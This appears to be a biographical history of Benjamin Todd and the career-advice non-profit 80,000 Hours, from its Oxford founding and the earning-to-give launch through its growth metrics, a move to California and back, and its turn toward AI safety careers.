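# Benjamin Todd: from Oxford to co-founding and leading 80,000 Hours

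## Oxford and the founding of 80,000 Hours, 2007–2012

Benjamin Todd is the president and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice on choosing between them. The name refers to the approximate number of working hours in a career. Todd ran the organisation for about ten years, until May 2022, and now writes mainly about advanced AI. 80,000 Hours is one of the groups that started effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. On his website, Todd cites the organisation's own figures of more than 10 million readers and over 3,000 people who moved into higher-impact careers, some of them in AI safety and pandemic prevention.

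Most of the detail about the early years comes from Todd's memory. Rob Wiblin, a longtime colleague, asked him about the organisation's history in a long interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022. It came out in late 2023. Documents from 2011 and 2012 confirm much, but not all, of his account.

### Climate campaigning, Balliol and the pledge

Todd's first cause was climate change. As a teenager he read a summary of the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and turned it into posters for his school's walls. He says they convinced no one. When he left, he wrote an environmental audit of the school, which covered solar panels and ways to circulate air without using energy. The deputy headmaster replied that the school had started an organic garden. This did not satisfy Todd, who thinks he had by then been influenced by David MacKay,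 the physicist who wrote *Sustainable Energy — Without the Hot Air*. MacKay calculated energy use and called for a plan that adds up, which means starting with the big items.

The University of Oxford's alumni event notice *You have 80,000 hours in your career* lists Todd as "Balliol, 2008". He studied physics and philosophy at Oxford for four years and kept campaigning, helping to persuade professors to lecture on climate change from the perspective of their own subjects. He also attended many talks, and in his second year he heard Toby Ord, an Oxford ethicist, speak at a lunchtime series run by the college chaplain. In 2009 Ord had helped launch Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities.

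Ord began with Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which will pay about £20,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), or one year of life in full health. He then showed ways to buy such a year for £2,000, others for £200, and a few that might cost only £20, at which price £20,000 would buy a thousand healthy years instead of one.

Todd cites published figures for this range in the notes to the *Introduction* to 80,000 Hours' current career guide. NICE, the body that judges medicines for the NHS, regards £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as good value. Of 108 interventions that the Disease Control Priorities Project evaluated in developing countries, only five cost more than £20,000 for a roughly comparable year of health, and the cheapest cost £10 to £20 in today's prices. The comparison slightly overstates NHS costs, since NICE's figure is closer to a ceiling than an average, and much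 NHS care costs less. The lowest estimates for developing countries are also probably too low, because the interventions that come top of a long list of uncertain estimates have probably benefited from errors in their favour. Further study will tend to move their estimates closer to the rest (regression to the mean). Todd said in 2022 that nobody had yet done much rigorous research on how to correct for this, or on how much interventions differ.

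Ord convinced him at once. Todd signed the pledge about a week later and describes himself as the first member who was not a founder or one of Ord's friends. His first donation, as he remembers it, still went to 10:10, a campaign to cut Britain's carbon emissions by 10%, rather than to a charity the group recommended. He also continued to plan for a career in climate economics.

### From charities to careers

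By 2010 Todd had to think about what to do after his degree, and he applied Ord's argument to careers. He reasoned that if some charities do a thousand times as much good per pound as others, then some careers presumably do a thousand times as much good as others, if only because a person can choose to work at the better charity. In the career guide he uses a more cautious factor of 100, and concludes that ten years at one of the most effective organisations could achieve as much as 1,000 years at a typical one.

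This is the weakest step in the early thinking. Ord's figures measure what an extra pound buys, not what an extra employee adds. A charity that distributes vaccines very cheaply may have a hundred good applicants for each post but too little money for vaccines. A donor would then add a lot, and another applicant almost nothing. The person also has to be good at the work. In a review covering 2014 and early 2015, published on its *Our mistakes* page, 80,000 Hours conceded that it had not emphasised personal fit enough.

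Todd and his friends saw part of the difficulty, which they called replaceability, the idea that taking a job adds only the difference between you and whoever would otherwise have had it. Ord explained the idea to Todd early on, and Todd thinks the essayist Brian Tomasik had already written about it on his blog. Tomasik had also written about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the salary. The two ideas support each other. If a charity worker's replacement would have done nearly as well, the worker's contribution is small, whereas the replacement for a banker who donates would probably have kept the money.

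In a November 2011 blog comment, "Ben, 80,000 Hours member", who is very likely Todd, compared two careers he might take. He could become a fundraiser for Oxfam at £30,000 a year. Or he could become a management consultant, and within a few years he might earn £100,000, live on £30,000 and use the other £70,000 to employ somebody far better at fundraising. He added that Oxfam would fill the fundraising job anyway, with somebody perhaps slightly worse than him.

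He took the idea furthest in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference* (Todd 2012), which Ord supervised. In it he defended what he called the Dominance Thesis. According to a machine-written abstract in an online bibliography, he held that the consequences of each option, after allowing for replaceability, are enough to settle which career an ethically minded person should take. He considered moral limits on what one may do and the bad signal that some jobs send, and answered that the consequences often outweigh them. Three years later, 80,000 Hours listed an "overly simple view of replaceability" among its mistakes, and worried that it had led some people to turn down jobs at high-impact organisations they should have accepted.

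### The lecture, the summer group and the name

At a Giving What We Can committee meeting, Todd mentioned that he was thinking of giving a talk on which career has the highest impact. Will MacAskill, a doctoral student in philosophy and another of the group's founders, had been planning the same talk. They wrote it together over about a month, practised it in Todd's room at Balliol and gave it in February 2011.

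In the first half, MacAskill argued that earning to give could do much more good than working directly for a non-profit, and said he had decided to give away everything he earned above roughly £20,000 a year after tax. In the second half, which Todd says no one remembered, Todd argued that several things could definitely beat earning to give: research, government and policy work, and advocacy, where one person who persuades several others multiplies the effect.

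Todd told 80,000 Hours that 20 or 25 people came to the lecture and that perhaps six of them, depending on how one counts, completely changed their careers. In the career guide he gives the figure as five out of "30 or so". The share is striking in both accounts, between a sixth and nearly a third. But people who attend a lecture on high-impact careers are already inclined to change theirs, and nobody recorded what these listeners would otherwise have done. Todd calls the counterfactuals for the organisation's early successes "super messy".

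One of the listeners, Richard Batty, told MacAskill afterwards to start an organisation. That summer Batty, MacAskill, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade set up a group called High Impact Careers. Todd was not much involved, and describes himself as "a bit checked out" for some months. He came back in August or September and took charge, though he is not sure that he had the title of chief executive.

Todd hated the group's original name. A helper called Tom proposed 70,000 Hours, after the opening line of a philosophy paper by MacAskill, which 80,000 Hours lists as *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*. The group voted for it. Todd then asked around, and a friend, a professor of poetry, thought 80,000 had a better rhythm. Working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years also comes to 80,000 hours, and MacAskill changed his paper to match. Todd dates the change to about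 October 2011. The *80,000 Hours* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, says the older name lasted "for a year or so", which cannot be right, because the group launched under the new name that November.

This sequence explains why sources disagree about who founded 80,000 Hours and when. Todd and MacAskill wrote the lecture, MacAskill and three listeners formed the group, and Todd then led it for a decade. 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* page, about the launch interview, calls MacAskill the "founder". Todd is "CEO and co-founder" in the author note to the organisation's first book, *80,000 Hours* (Todd, 2017), and "founder" on his own website; his current publisher uses both words. "Co-founder" fits his own account best. The lecture, the group, the name and the launch all date from 2011. When 80,000 Hours wrote in 2020 that Todd and MacAskill founded it "back in 2012", the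 writer was most likely counting from the first paid staff. *Making the Most of Your 80,000 Hours in the Office* (Smith, 2017), an interview with Todd, says he started full-time in July 2012, right after he graduated.

Another reason for founding a separate organisation, according to Todd, was that some of the group wanted one that could speak prominently about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), while Giving What We Can kept to poverty. MacAskill did not mention existential risk in his launch-day post, nor did 80,000 Hours in its announcement, so this motive rests on Todd's recollection. One such risk, from AI, became the main focus of the organisation's advice only years later.

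### The launch and the case against it

Giving What We Can had won a lot of press coverage with a story about Oxford academics who gave their money away, and the new group used the same approach, with help from the university's press office. Todd writes in the career guide that "we were invited to speak on the BBC", but in the interview he describes a pitch, possibly made in a pub by Niel Bowerman, an early colleague. The BBC then moved the date forward, and the group, which did not yet have a proper website, wrote one overnight.

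On 22 November 2011 MacAskill appeared on *Today*, BBC radio's morning news programme. 80,000 Hours (2011) announced, "Become a banker. An ethical banker." The same day, he made the case in the Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a post on Oxford's practical ethics blog. He argued that a banker could earn well over £6 million in a career, and that half of that would pay for several charity workers. If you turned down the charity job, someone else would do it, but nobody else would make your donations. He added that money can be moved to the best cause, while a charity worker has less choice of where to work. He gave one sentence to careers in research and careers with influence. He also said that each of the 40 or so members could expect to save over 10,000 lives, which for a banker who gave £3 million works out at about £300 a life. The post doesn't show how he calculated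 the number of lives.

The first reader to comment, Anthony Drinkwater, posed as a professional hit man and asked whether he could join. He said he would earn ten times as much, give half away and fund several dozen charity workers, and that if he declined the work another hit man would take it. The joke raised a serious objection, because none of MacAskill's premises depends on what the banker's job involves. MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, which allows someone to cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good, but not as a means to it. On this view, a hit man kills in order to be paid, whereas a banker who does damage would gladly earn the same money without it. Drinkwater asked whether a drunk driver could say the same, and MacAskill replied that the drunk driver is not pursuing any greater good.

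That may be enough to exclude the hit man, but it adds a moral rule from outside the original argument and leaves open how much harm a banker's side-effects do. Another reader raised this point, arguing that finance makes much of its profit by extracting money from everyone else and draws away physicists who might have worked on fusion. In an unsigned reply, the group urged anyone who could do huge good as a physicist to do so, and said its advice applied only to typical physicists. Around 2015 a critic returned to careers in finance on the same blog, in the Uehiro Centre's post *If you want to do the most good*. She argued that a donor can easily count the lives a donation saves but can hardly begin to count those that speculation damages, so the sum will look better than it is. She added that replaceability alone would permit anything that somebody else is willing to do. The philosopher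 Richard Yetter Chappell suggested in reply that jobs that consist in violating people's rights should be ruled out, and that replaceability applies only to jobs whose harms are indirect. She thought that would work in most cases but leave grey areas. The dispute depends largely on how much harm one additional banker does, which neither she nor MacAskill estimated.

On the radio, the presenter John Humphrys raised two more practical objections: that if everyone followed the advice there would be no charity workers, and that young people who intend to give tend to lose the intention as they age. MacAskill replied to the first that charity jobs were heavily oversubscribed and that 80,000 Hours was not nearly persuasive enough to leave them unfilled. To the second, 80,000 Hours answered that it intended to build a community whose members would hold one another to their aims, though in November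 2011 this was still only a hope. The argument continued in Oxford, and in May 2012 The Oxford Left Review's *Issue 7* (2012) printed a debate on ethical careers between Todd, Sebastian Farquhar and Pete Mills.

Todd now thinks the publicity was probably a mistake. He says it brought attention, but for years afterwards people thought 80,000 Hours was only about earning to give, and some even missed that the banker was supposed to give the money away. In his view, the group could have presented earning to give as one option among several, avoided the media, and continued the university talks that were changing people's plans. The organisation's own review is good evidence that the misunderstanding lasted. It found that many attendees at a conference in August 2014, "supposedly the people who know us best", saw the organisation mainly as an advocate of earning to give. It is harder to know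 whether the talks would have drawn the same audiences without the BBC coverage.

He is less convincing when he suggests that people remembered a cruder version of a message that was "always more nuanced". The launch material doesn't support this, although the second half of the February lecture does. Todd recalls that the group's publicity for the freshers' fair that autumn included a poster asking whether a doctor or a banker has more impact. "Become a banker" was also the organisation's own wording, not a journalist's. The critic on the Oxford blog reports that MacAskill later described the heavy emphasis as "a marketing strategy".

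### The choice of 2012

Todd ran 80,000 Hours part-time through his fourth year. He says he did the minimum needed for the grades he wanted, but he still got a first. He had two other serious options. One was to go into investing, where he could have earned to give. He had done two internships at Orbis, an investment firm, and says he was the first undergraduate to intern there as an analyst. The other was a doctorate on the economics of climate change, following a summer research project in climate physics. He remembers discussing the choice with MacAskill and Bowerman on a train back from a retreat in Wales. He does not recall anyone advising him against 80,000 Hours.

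Todd applied the multiplier argument from his own half of the lecture. As an investor he could donate one salary, but at 80,000 Hours he might persuade several people to donate theirs. He also made something close to a swap with an acquaintance he calls only Matt, who was choosing between a charity job and Jane Street, a trading firm. Matt would earn more than Todd could, and Todd seemed better suited to running something new, so Matt went to Jane Street and became an early donor to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity set up in Oxford in 2011 to house both Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. In July 2012 Todd became one of CEA's first five employees, on a salary near the minimum wage. In a TEDx talk a few years later, *To Find Work You Love, Don't Follow Your Passion*, he said that finance might not have been fulfilling and that he founded the organisation instead of settling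 on a career. Both accounts can be true, though the talk makes the decision sound much less calculated.

Todd now thinks he was wrong to compare the three paths by their impact over the next five or ten years and ignore career capital, the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that put a person in a better position to have impact later. The group did not yet have the concept. Todd adds that having it might have made his decision worse, because people tend to equate career capital with obvious credentials, and he would then have leaned towards finance or the doctorate. He believes that 80,000 Hours gave him more career capital than either would have, and calls the episode "a double mistake that cancelled out". He is judging a project that survived and grew. Someone who made the same choice at 22 but saw the project fold after a year, with little in savings and no doctorate, might have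 drawn the opposite lesson.

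## Building the organisation, 2012–2017

### Interns and borrowed rooms

Todd's starting salary at CEA was about £15,000 a year, and it rose to the low £20,000s after a year or two. He gave these figures from memory in the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, but they fit the accounts. The whole organisation spent only £23,100 in 2012, according to 80,000 Hours' annual review (2016).

The staff had no proper office. They spent the first summer on a balcony above a college dining hall where a couple of hundred people ate, and then worked for some months in a library canteen. Later they rented the back room of an estate agent's, which they reached by walking past the agents. Eight or ten people shared the room, and an early donor who visited asked, "is this legal?" Todd mostly worked from home.

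Many of the people in the room were interns, some from North America, who were unpaid apart from perhaps a small travel grant. They wanted to choose their own projects. One wrote a long report on moral philosophy as a high-impact career, arguing that Peter Singer had saved so many lives that the average for moral philosophers would be high even if all the others had achieved nothing. That average is a poor guide to what one more philosopher would add, and 80,000 Hours never published the report. Another intern cared about animals and spent the internship setting up what became Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. Todd calls this "a good example of being super unfocused", but it may also have been the programme's best result. By late 2016 Animal Charity Evaluators had directed £2.4 million to the charities it recommended, more than three times what 80,000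 Hours had spent since 2011, though some of that money would presumably have gone to the same charities anyway.

Todd remembers cutting the number of interns sharply after the first summer, but according to the records this happened about a year later. Labour more than doubled in 2013, to 7.5 person-years, of which full-time staff contributed only 2.2. In its *Review of progress July 2013 to April 2014* (80,000 Hours, 2014), the organisation named the size of the team as its main mistake of the period. Interns produced talks and blog posts, but they took up the time of the few people who could work out what 80,000 Hours should do.

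### A service instead of a campaign

In the second half of 2012, Todd and his colleagues chose to move "from a campaign to a service", as they put it in *Our strategic review May 2014* (80,000 Hours, 2014). They would provide information on how to do more good to people who already wanted to, rather than try to convince the public to give away 10% of their income or take earning to give seriously. Todd thought that there were plenty of such people, that the existing advice was very bad, and that readers would prefer being helped to being told off.

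For similar reasons, he opposed a plan to start local groups that would promote effective altruism under its own name. He expected that volunteers would run poor events, and he thought effective altruism was too abstract to promote directly. He now thinks he was too slow to notice that effective altruism itself was taking off. The two models were also less distinct than he suggests, since 80,000 Hours later judged its service by how many users changed their plans.

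The careers pledge was part of the older model. Members promised to try to lead a high-impact career, as members of Giving What We Can promised money, and each had a profile on a small social network with search and comments. In 2013 Ozzie Gooen, who was working on the website, gave a presentation on its "technical debt", the extra maintenance that hastily written software needs later. He said that maintaining the network would take most of his time and proposed closing it. Todd took some persuading but now thinks Gooen was right, although he also thinks they could have kept the pledge itself as a simple list of names. The network probably closed gradually, since the plan of May 2014 still included a members' directory. A LinkedIn group later attracted over 20,000 members, who keep their own profiles up to date.

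With fewer things to maintain, the team tested whether its advice changed people's minds. It gave 18 people an in-depth case study, with about 25 hours of research each, and another 18 a single meeting. It counted someone as having changed their mind if their confidence in a career option moved by more than 20%. Ten people in the first group and seven in the second did, so most of the effect did not seem to depend on the research. There was no comparison group, and with only 18 people in each group, the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A wider search found 107 changes of plan since 2011, and over 30 of these people said the website was the only cause.

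Because of that last figure, Todd decided to put online content first, but he continued coaching too. With the equivalent of two full-time staff split between them, neither went well. By the end of 2014 over 100 people were waiting for a coaching reply, and for a year from September 2013 the website had no summary of its advice, as 80,000 Hours admits in its list of mistakes.

### Y Combinator

Y Combinator, a Californian accelerator that gives young companies money and three months of intensive coaching, had recently begun to accept non-profits. Todd thinks 80,000 Hours first applied in 2014; the organisation's review dates the application and rejection to between July 2013 and April 2014. He stayed in touch with Kate Courteau, who ran the non-profit programme, and spent about a year working out how the organisation could get in.

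80,000 Hours got into Y Combinator in June 2015. In *What's it like being a nonprofit in Y Combinator?* (80,000 Hours, 2015), Todd explained that non-profits received a $100,000 donation, while companies received a $120,000 investment, and that about 1% of applicants succeeded. Former users had donated $200,000 and some users were paying for coaching, which gave the application some solid evidence. Todd had also argued that 80,000 Hours could grow by partly automating its coaching and hiring more coaches, but within two months of arriving he had put the coaching aside.

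The advice on hiring surprised Todd most. Y Combinator's partners told founders not to hire until they had a product that people clearly wanted. If two founders have £100,000 and spend £50,000 a year, they have two years to find out what works. If they hire enough people to spend £250,000 a year, the money lasts less than five months, and they lose much of that time to managing the new staff. This calculation assumes that new staff neither raise money nor help find what works any faster, which Todd accepts because he thinks only founders are usually good at finding it. The advice also matched his experience in 2014 and early 2015, when he tried out several new people in long, part-time and often remote trials, which mostly failed and strained relationships.

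The partners also said that a company should hire quickly once it had shown that its product worked. Todd was slower to follow this advice. 80,000 Hours believed by December 2016 that its programmes worked and wanted to expand them, but it planned no hiring for six months, partly because he could not easily manage more people.

Y Combinator expected each start-up to run one programme and make one number grow. Todd chose the time people spent reading the website and aimed to increase it by 10% a week, which would multiply it about 140 times in a year. Reading time rose from 50 hours a day to 170 in the first two months. Todd (2015), in *Take the growth approach to evaluating startup non-profits, not the marginal approach*, worried that many effective altruists were judging young non-profits in the wrong way, and pointed out that Google made no revenue in its first two years. However, many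 companies that failed also made no revenue early on. A company must also find paying customers eventually, while a non-profit can keep increasing a number that nobody outside checks, so the argument depends on whether the number is a good measure of progress.

### Articles instead of calls

Todd compares advice calls with articles by how much extra work each additional user requires. Each adviser can take a limited number of calls, so advising twice as many people requires roughly twice as many advisers. An article takes the same work to write whether a hundred people read it or a million. A team of four could in theory reach millions of readers, but Todd estimates that they could advise perhaps 200 people a year.

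Readers are much less likely than advisees to change their plans, though. About 0.06% of the website's visitors changed their plans in 2016, compared with seven in 18 people after a single meeting in the earlier test, which used a looser standard. Allowing for staff time, 80,000 Hours judged in December 2016 that online content and in-person advice were producing similar numbers of changes. The case for articles therefore rested on future readers, since an article that ranks well in Google keeps attracting them after its author has moved on.

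80,000 Hours suspended one-to-one advice in the summer of 2015 and did not make it a main programme again until 2017. In its place, the team developed a four-hour workshop, which it gave 48 times in 2016, reaching over 2,000 people. About 10% changed their plans, so a workshop for 30 people produced around three changes. Individual advice would have taken about 24 hours to produce the same number. The workshop also let Todd test material on an audience before writing it up.

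Todd began turning the workshop into a new career guide in February 2016 and finished the first version, eight articles totalling over 20,000 words, in May. He wrote much of it abroad. Only three of the full-time staff worked in the same place, so they moved to Chiang Mai in Thailand, and then to Chengdu in China, where Todd spoke the language. Todd remembers spending five or six weeks in Thailand and about three in China; Wiblin remembers longer stays in both. Peter McIntyre, hired that March to run the workshops, spent his first three weeks in Chengdu, so the trips fell in the middle of the writing. Todd and Wiblin both think the distance from other organisations helped them concentrate.

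The guide and Todd's TEDx talk both argued against the advice to "follow your passion". Todd advised people instead to get good at something that helps others, and to expect passion to follow. In the talk, he cited a survey in which Canadian students mostly named passions such as sport and the arts, which employ only a few per cent of workers. This is good evidence that most people cannot make a living from their passion, but not that those who can would be happier doing something else. By late 2016, the talk was getting over 30,000 views a month.

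That autumn the team turned the guide into a book. A free giveaway in December and £10,000 of Facebook advertising brought in over 15,000 newsletter subscribers. A fully rewritten edition followed in May 2026 (The Cognitive Revolution, *Your Biggest Lever*).

### How fast it grew

Todd says that between 2014 and about 2017, with around five staff, 80,000 Hours grew its website traffic from 100,000 to around 1.5 million a year and its newsletter to about 150,000 subscribers. The figures it published at the time mostly support his account.

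| Year | Unique visitors | New subscribers | Spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 91,999 | 1,943 | £116,019 | 2.2 |
| 2014 | 149,164 | 2,283 | £121,003 | 2.1 |
| 2015 | 513,697 | 23,271 | £221,380 | 3.2 |
| 2016 (to November) | 834,310 | 56,173 | £228,080 | 4.1 |

His starting figure fits 2013 better than 2014. In its *Annual review December 2017* (80,000 Hours, 2017), the organisation reported that web traffic grew by 80% that year, which would take the total to 1.5 million or slightly more. New subscriptions also grew by 80%, so 150,000 is plausible even if many people had left the list. "Around five" is a fair average for the staff, but by the end of 2017 there were seven besides Todd, and costs had roughly doubled in a year.

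It is harder to say how much of this was due to Y Combinator. MacAskill, who took part in the programme, wrote in *Why nonprofits should apply to Y Combinator* (2017) that it helped 80,000 Hours to grow its key metric twelvefold the following year. The annual totals show a smaller increase, with changed plans up about sixfold from 2015 to 2016, or threefold when weighted for importance. MacAskill may have been comparing single months. The programme also coincided with the publication of his book on effective altruism in the summer of 2015 and with a more prominent newsletter appeal on the website, which raised the share of visitors who signed up from 0.2% to over 1%. Changes of plan from the online guide were already increasing before Y Combinator, from 1.3 to 6.5 a month by April 2015, according to 80,000 Hours' *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015).

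### Counting changed plans

Todd valued visitors and subscribers only as a way to get people to change careers. In its *End of year update on plan changes* (80,000 Hours, 2016), the organisation counted a "significant plan change" when someone said in a survey that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. From October 2015, staff rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 so that the total would not grow simply by adding small changes.

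In the twelve months to November 2016, 80,000 Hours recorded 793 career plan changes rated 0.1, 653 rated 1 and 19 rated 10, for a weighted total of 922. Taking the Giving What We Can pledge might typically count as 1. Of 32 changes rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, half were moves to effective altruist organisations, and most of the others involved large donations, student groups or AI safety.

Some of the recorded growth came from better counting. 80,000 Hours dated each change to when it heard about it, rather than when it happened, and acknowledged that part of the 2016 increase came from surveying more users. In 2014 the organisation reported 59 changes for 2013, but its 2017 review gives 21 for the same year.

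The larger problem is knowing what people would have done otherwise. Michael Page, a lawyer who gave away most of his income, left his job to work at CEA after reading an article by 80,000 Hours. He estimated a 75% chance that he would still have been earning to give if he hadn't read it, falling to 50% in five years' time. 80,000 Hours thought he would probably have moved within one to ten years anyway, so the article at most brought the change forward.

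Small differences in such assumptions greatly changed the results. In 2017 the organisation multiplied its 3,200 recorded changes by 30 remaining years of work and got 96,000 years of influenced careers, about 5,000 times the 19 years its core staff had put in. If it counted only the hundred changes rated 10 and assumed it had brought each forward by two years, the ratio fell to 11. It also tried to put a dollar value on the changes by asking how much extra money donors should be willing to give up for them. One person accounted for $20 million of the roughly $56 million total, and the estimate for that person ranged from $700,000 to $60 million.

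These prices relied heavily on a survey of about 30 leaders in effective altruism, who said how much they would pay to keep recent recruits. The prices would be too high if the leaders ignored replaceability, though in principle they could have allowed for it. 80,000 Hours later said it should have been more sceptical of their answers and had given too little thought to the time senior staff spend hiring and managing new people.

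Nick Beckstead, a trustee, reviewed the organisation's performance in May 2013 and criticised how it documented career changes, including whether they were improvements. MacAskill, then writing as Crouch, told readers that he had seen no convincing argument that a dollar given to 80,000 Hours or Giving What We Can did less than a dollar's worth of good, and offered to send his calculations to anyone who asked. This put the burden of proof on critics, who had much less of the data. In a later fundraising appeal, 80,000 Hours admitted that its evidence was less robust than some other organisations'.

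Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at one of 80,000 Hours' funders, asked some of the people behind the best cases in the 2018 evaluation for more detail about what they would have done without the organisation. Several gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed, and she estimated that it had overstated its effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours agreed that it had been "overly credulous" and replaced the rating system, adding that many donors had never found the ratings useful.

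## Expansion, handover and the FTX collapse, 2017–2023

### More programmes, the same number of readers

80,000 Hours' website stopped growing soon after Todd finished the career guide. It had about 1.6 million visitors in both 2017 and 2018, and did not pass that until 2020. Yet 2017 was also the best year for career changes that the organisation had measured. Todd said in his June 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours that neither fact was clear at the time.

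The delay between reading and acting explains part of this. On average, people reported a large career change about two years after first using the website, so many of those who reported one in 2017 had started reading around 2015. In February 2017 the staff also stopped giving workshops and returned to one-to-one advice, for people with a good chance of entering one of a short list of careers they called priority paths.

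In September 2017, the 80,000 Hours site had about 163,000 visitors, according to the organisation's annual review published that December. Some 3,000 spent at least five minutes on an article about a problem or a career, 225 applied for advice, and advisers spoke to 41. The staff expected about four of the 41 to make a change rated 10 within six months, and eight within 18 months. They recorded 50 such changes over the whole year, up from 19 in 2016.

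Much of 2017's lead comes from one person, whose change the staff rated at 1,000 points after extending their scale upwards. In its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours calculated that without this person the total would have risen by 31% in 2018 instead of falling. By 2022 the organisation had replaced the points system, but Todd said that 2017 still came first in the latest evaluation.

After bringing back one-to-one advice, Todd and his colleagues added three more programmes within a couple of years. They started a podcast of long interviews, hosted by Rob Wiblin, and built a job board. The third programme was headhunting, which meant finding candidates for particular jobs. Peter McIntyre, who had restarted the advice, came to think headhunting might do more good, so they split his team in two.

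Todd now finds it hard to see how he made "such an obvious mistake", given what Y Combinator had taught him about focus. He blames a habit of thinking at the margin that he considers common in effective altruism. A third good programme seems better than two, because its benefits are concrete, while the loss of focus is vague and spread across everyone. The organisation also started some programmes because they suited a particular person it wanted to hire or keep, which he now regards as a bad reason.

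Todd's later rule of thumb is to start a new programme only if it looks about three times as good as the existing ones. Headhunting had looked perhaps twice as good as advising, on little evidence. Rough estimates that favour a new idea tend to shrink when tested, another case of regression to the mean. If half of headhunting's advantage had disappeared, it would have been one and a half times as good as advising, and it would still have had to make up for months of setup during which the advising team could have grown instead. Todd did not derive the number three from data, and the right threshold presumably depends on how rough the estimate is.

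The 2018 review offers some support for his diagnosis. Articles had brought in most of the readers, but the equivalent of well under one full-time person was writing them that year. Several of the additions did well, however. The podcast grew from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers in 2018, and had about 100,000 by late 2023. Many episodes lasted two or three hours, yet in 2018 the average listener who started one heard more than half of it. Todd calls the podcast "clearly a great thing to have done". A strict rule about focus would have favoured turning down an earlier proposal for a podcast, in about 2013, but he suspects that doing so was a mistake.

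The case for one-to-one advice is also strong. In 2018 about 3,800 people joined the waiting list and 217 received advice, so a bigger audience would have achieved little without more advisers. Cullen, a law student advised in 2017, had been planning either to donate from a corporate lawyer's salary or to specialise in prison or environmental law. McIntyre suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job offer from a research centre in Oxford. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought this would have been quite unlikely otherwise. But advice could also do harm, and 80,000 Hours later disclosed that an adviser had been too relaxed about the risks of some biology research, which the advisee came to regret publishing.

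### California and back

Todd also regrets moving the organisation to the San Francisco Bay Area. The team decided on the move in 2016, the year after taking part in Y Combinator. The area was becoming the main hub of effective altruism, and Todd hoped to stay close to the founders and investors he had met there. Wiblin remembers hiring as the most important argument, because the United States had 330 million people, while Britain had 65 million and had just voted to leave the European Union.

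Within two years they were moving back. Lempel was the only American they hired in that time. The reviews for 2017 and 2018 list four other full-time recruits, one of them a returning employee. Todd attributes the lack of American hires partly to bad luck. He also thinks that about as many committed people were willing to move to London as to San Francisco, and that the organisation's contacts were mostly British. The links with Silicon Valley faded after the programme ended.

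Todd had written in the decision document that the move would be worse for him but worth it for the organisation. He underestimated how much this would bother him. He had left behind university friends who had nothing to do with effective altruism, and in Berkeley he knew almost nobody outside it. Wiblin had predicted that they would regret the move but by then be too committed to leave.

The team was about to sign a five-year lease on a San Francisco office when Lempel asked why they would stay, given that several of them were unhappy there. They polled the staff, reviewed recent hiring and chose London. The earlier move to California had contributed to a doubling of costs in 2017. 80,000 Hours lists three abandoned leases among its mistakes, after office searches that wasted hundreds of hours of staff time. The San Francisco lease appears to be one of them.

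Todd thinks that spending one to three months a year in California would have brought many of the same benefits with almost none of the drawbacks, though he adds that hiring Lempel alone may have justified the move. Five recruits are too few to tell whether California was a bad place to hire. A long visit first would have been an easy way to find out how the staff liked living there.

### How AI came to lead the advice

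Todd says that existential risk was a founding motive, and that by 2012 he, Niel Bowerman and others wanted to do something about it, though the launch material did not mention it. The organisation's documents over the years show that AI became prominent later. In the 2016 review, AI safety (research on preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm) was one of several fields entered by people whose career changes were rated highest.

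By December 2017, technical AI safety was the largest focus at 80,000 Hours, which considered it the most urgent area in which it could contribute. The organisation counted more than 15 people who were aiming to do such research at graduate school because of its help. They were typically in their early or mid twenties, had a quantitative degree, already knew about effective altruism and found the site's advice on AI safety unusually concrete. The way staff found advisees may have reinforced this focus, since an offer of help at the end of the main AI article brought in one or two very promising candidates a month from about 3,000 readers.

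A year later the organisation listed five main areas: AI, the risk of engineered or natural pandemics, research into global priorities, building effective altruism, and better decision-making in institutions. It described them as ways to improve the long-term future, or to help others do so. It also thought it had made the effective altruism community more longtermist, meaning more concerned with effects on distant future generations.

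Some readers concluded that only AI mattered. In November 2019 a post on the EA Forum described 80,000 Hours as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". Early in 2020 Brenton Mayer, who worked there, asked several highly engaged members of the community what they thought the organisation believed, and then asked the staff. The community members overestimated how highly it valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. The poll was small and informal, but the organisation accepted the criticism, published longer lists of other problems and careers, and used its podcast to air doubts about the focus on AI.

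By July 2022 the organisation had the opposite worry, writing that its recent articles had probably underemphasised AI and that AI safety was "probably the most pressing problem of our time".

### The guide, its replacement and Karnofsky's alternative

The same search for specialists changed the written advice. By 2018 the staff thought the career guide was too basic for the people they most wanted to advise, such as a computer scientist from a leading university who had already read about AI safety. Some outside advisers found the organisation's promotion "salesy" and its tone too credulous, though critics who feared that it put good people off usually could not point to particular articles. Todd and his colleagues began a more detailed "key ideas" series, which replaced the guide as the main introduction in April 2019.

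After they stopped updating the guide and marked its pages as out of date, people spent much less time reading it. In the same month they removed the newsletter appeal from the home page, which cut sign-ups by about 40% for eight months. These decisions probably prolonged the plateau. Some of the recovery in 2020 came from a widely shared article of good news about Covid-19, so the recovery is weak evidence that the new series had solved the problem.

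In a 2022 survey, the old guide had influenced more than a quarter of the recorded career changes among people who had discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022, well after its demotion. 80,000 Hours later brought the guide back, and Todd lists it on his website beside the key ideas series, since renamed the "advanced series".

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funded 80,000 Hours, questioned the organisation's framework for choosing a career. Todd summarised that framework in 2022 as asking which problems were most pressing, what would best address them, and which long-term career would lead there. Karnofsky suggested that people who shared his view of how important this century could be should instead look through a list of about ten aptitudes and ask what they could become amazing at.

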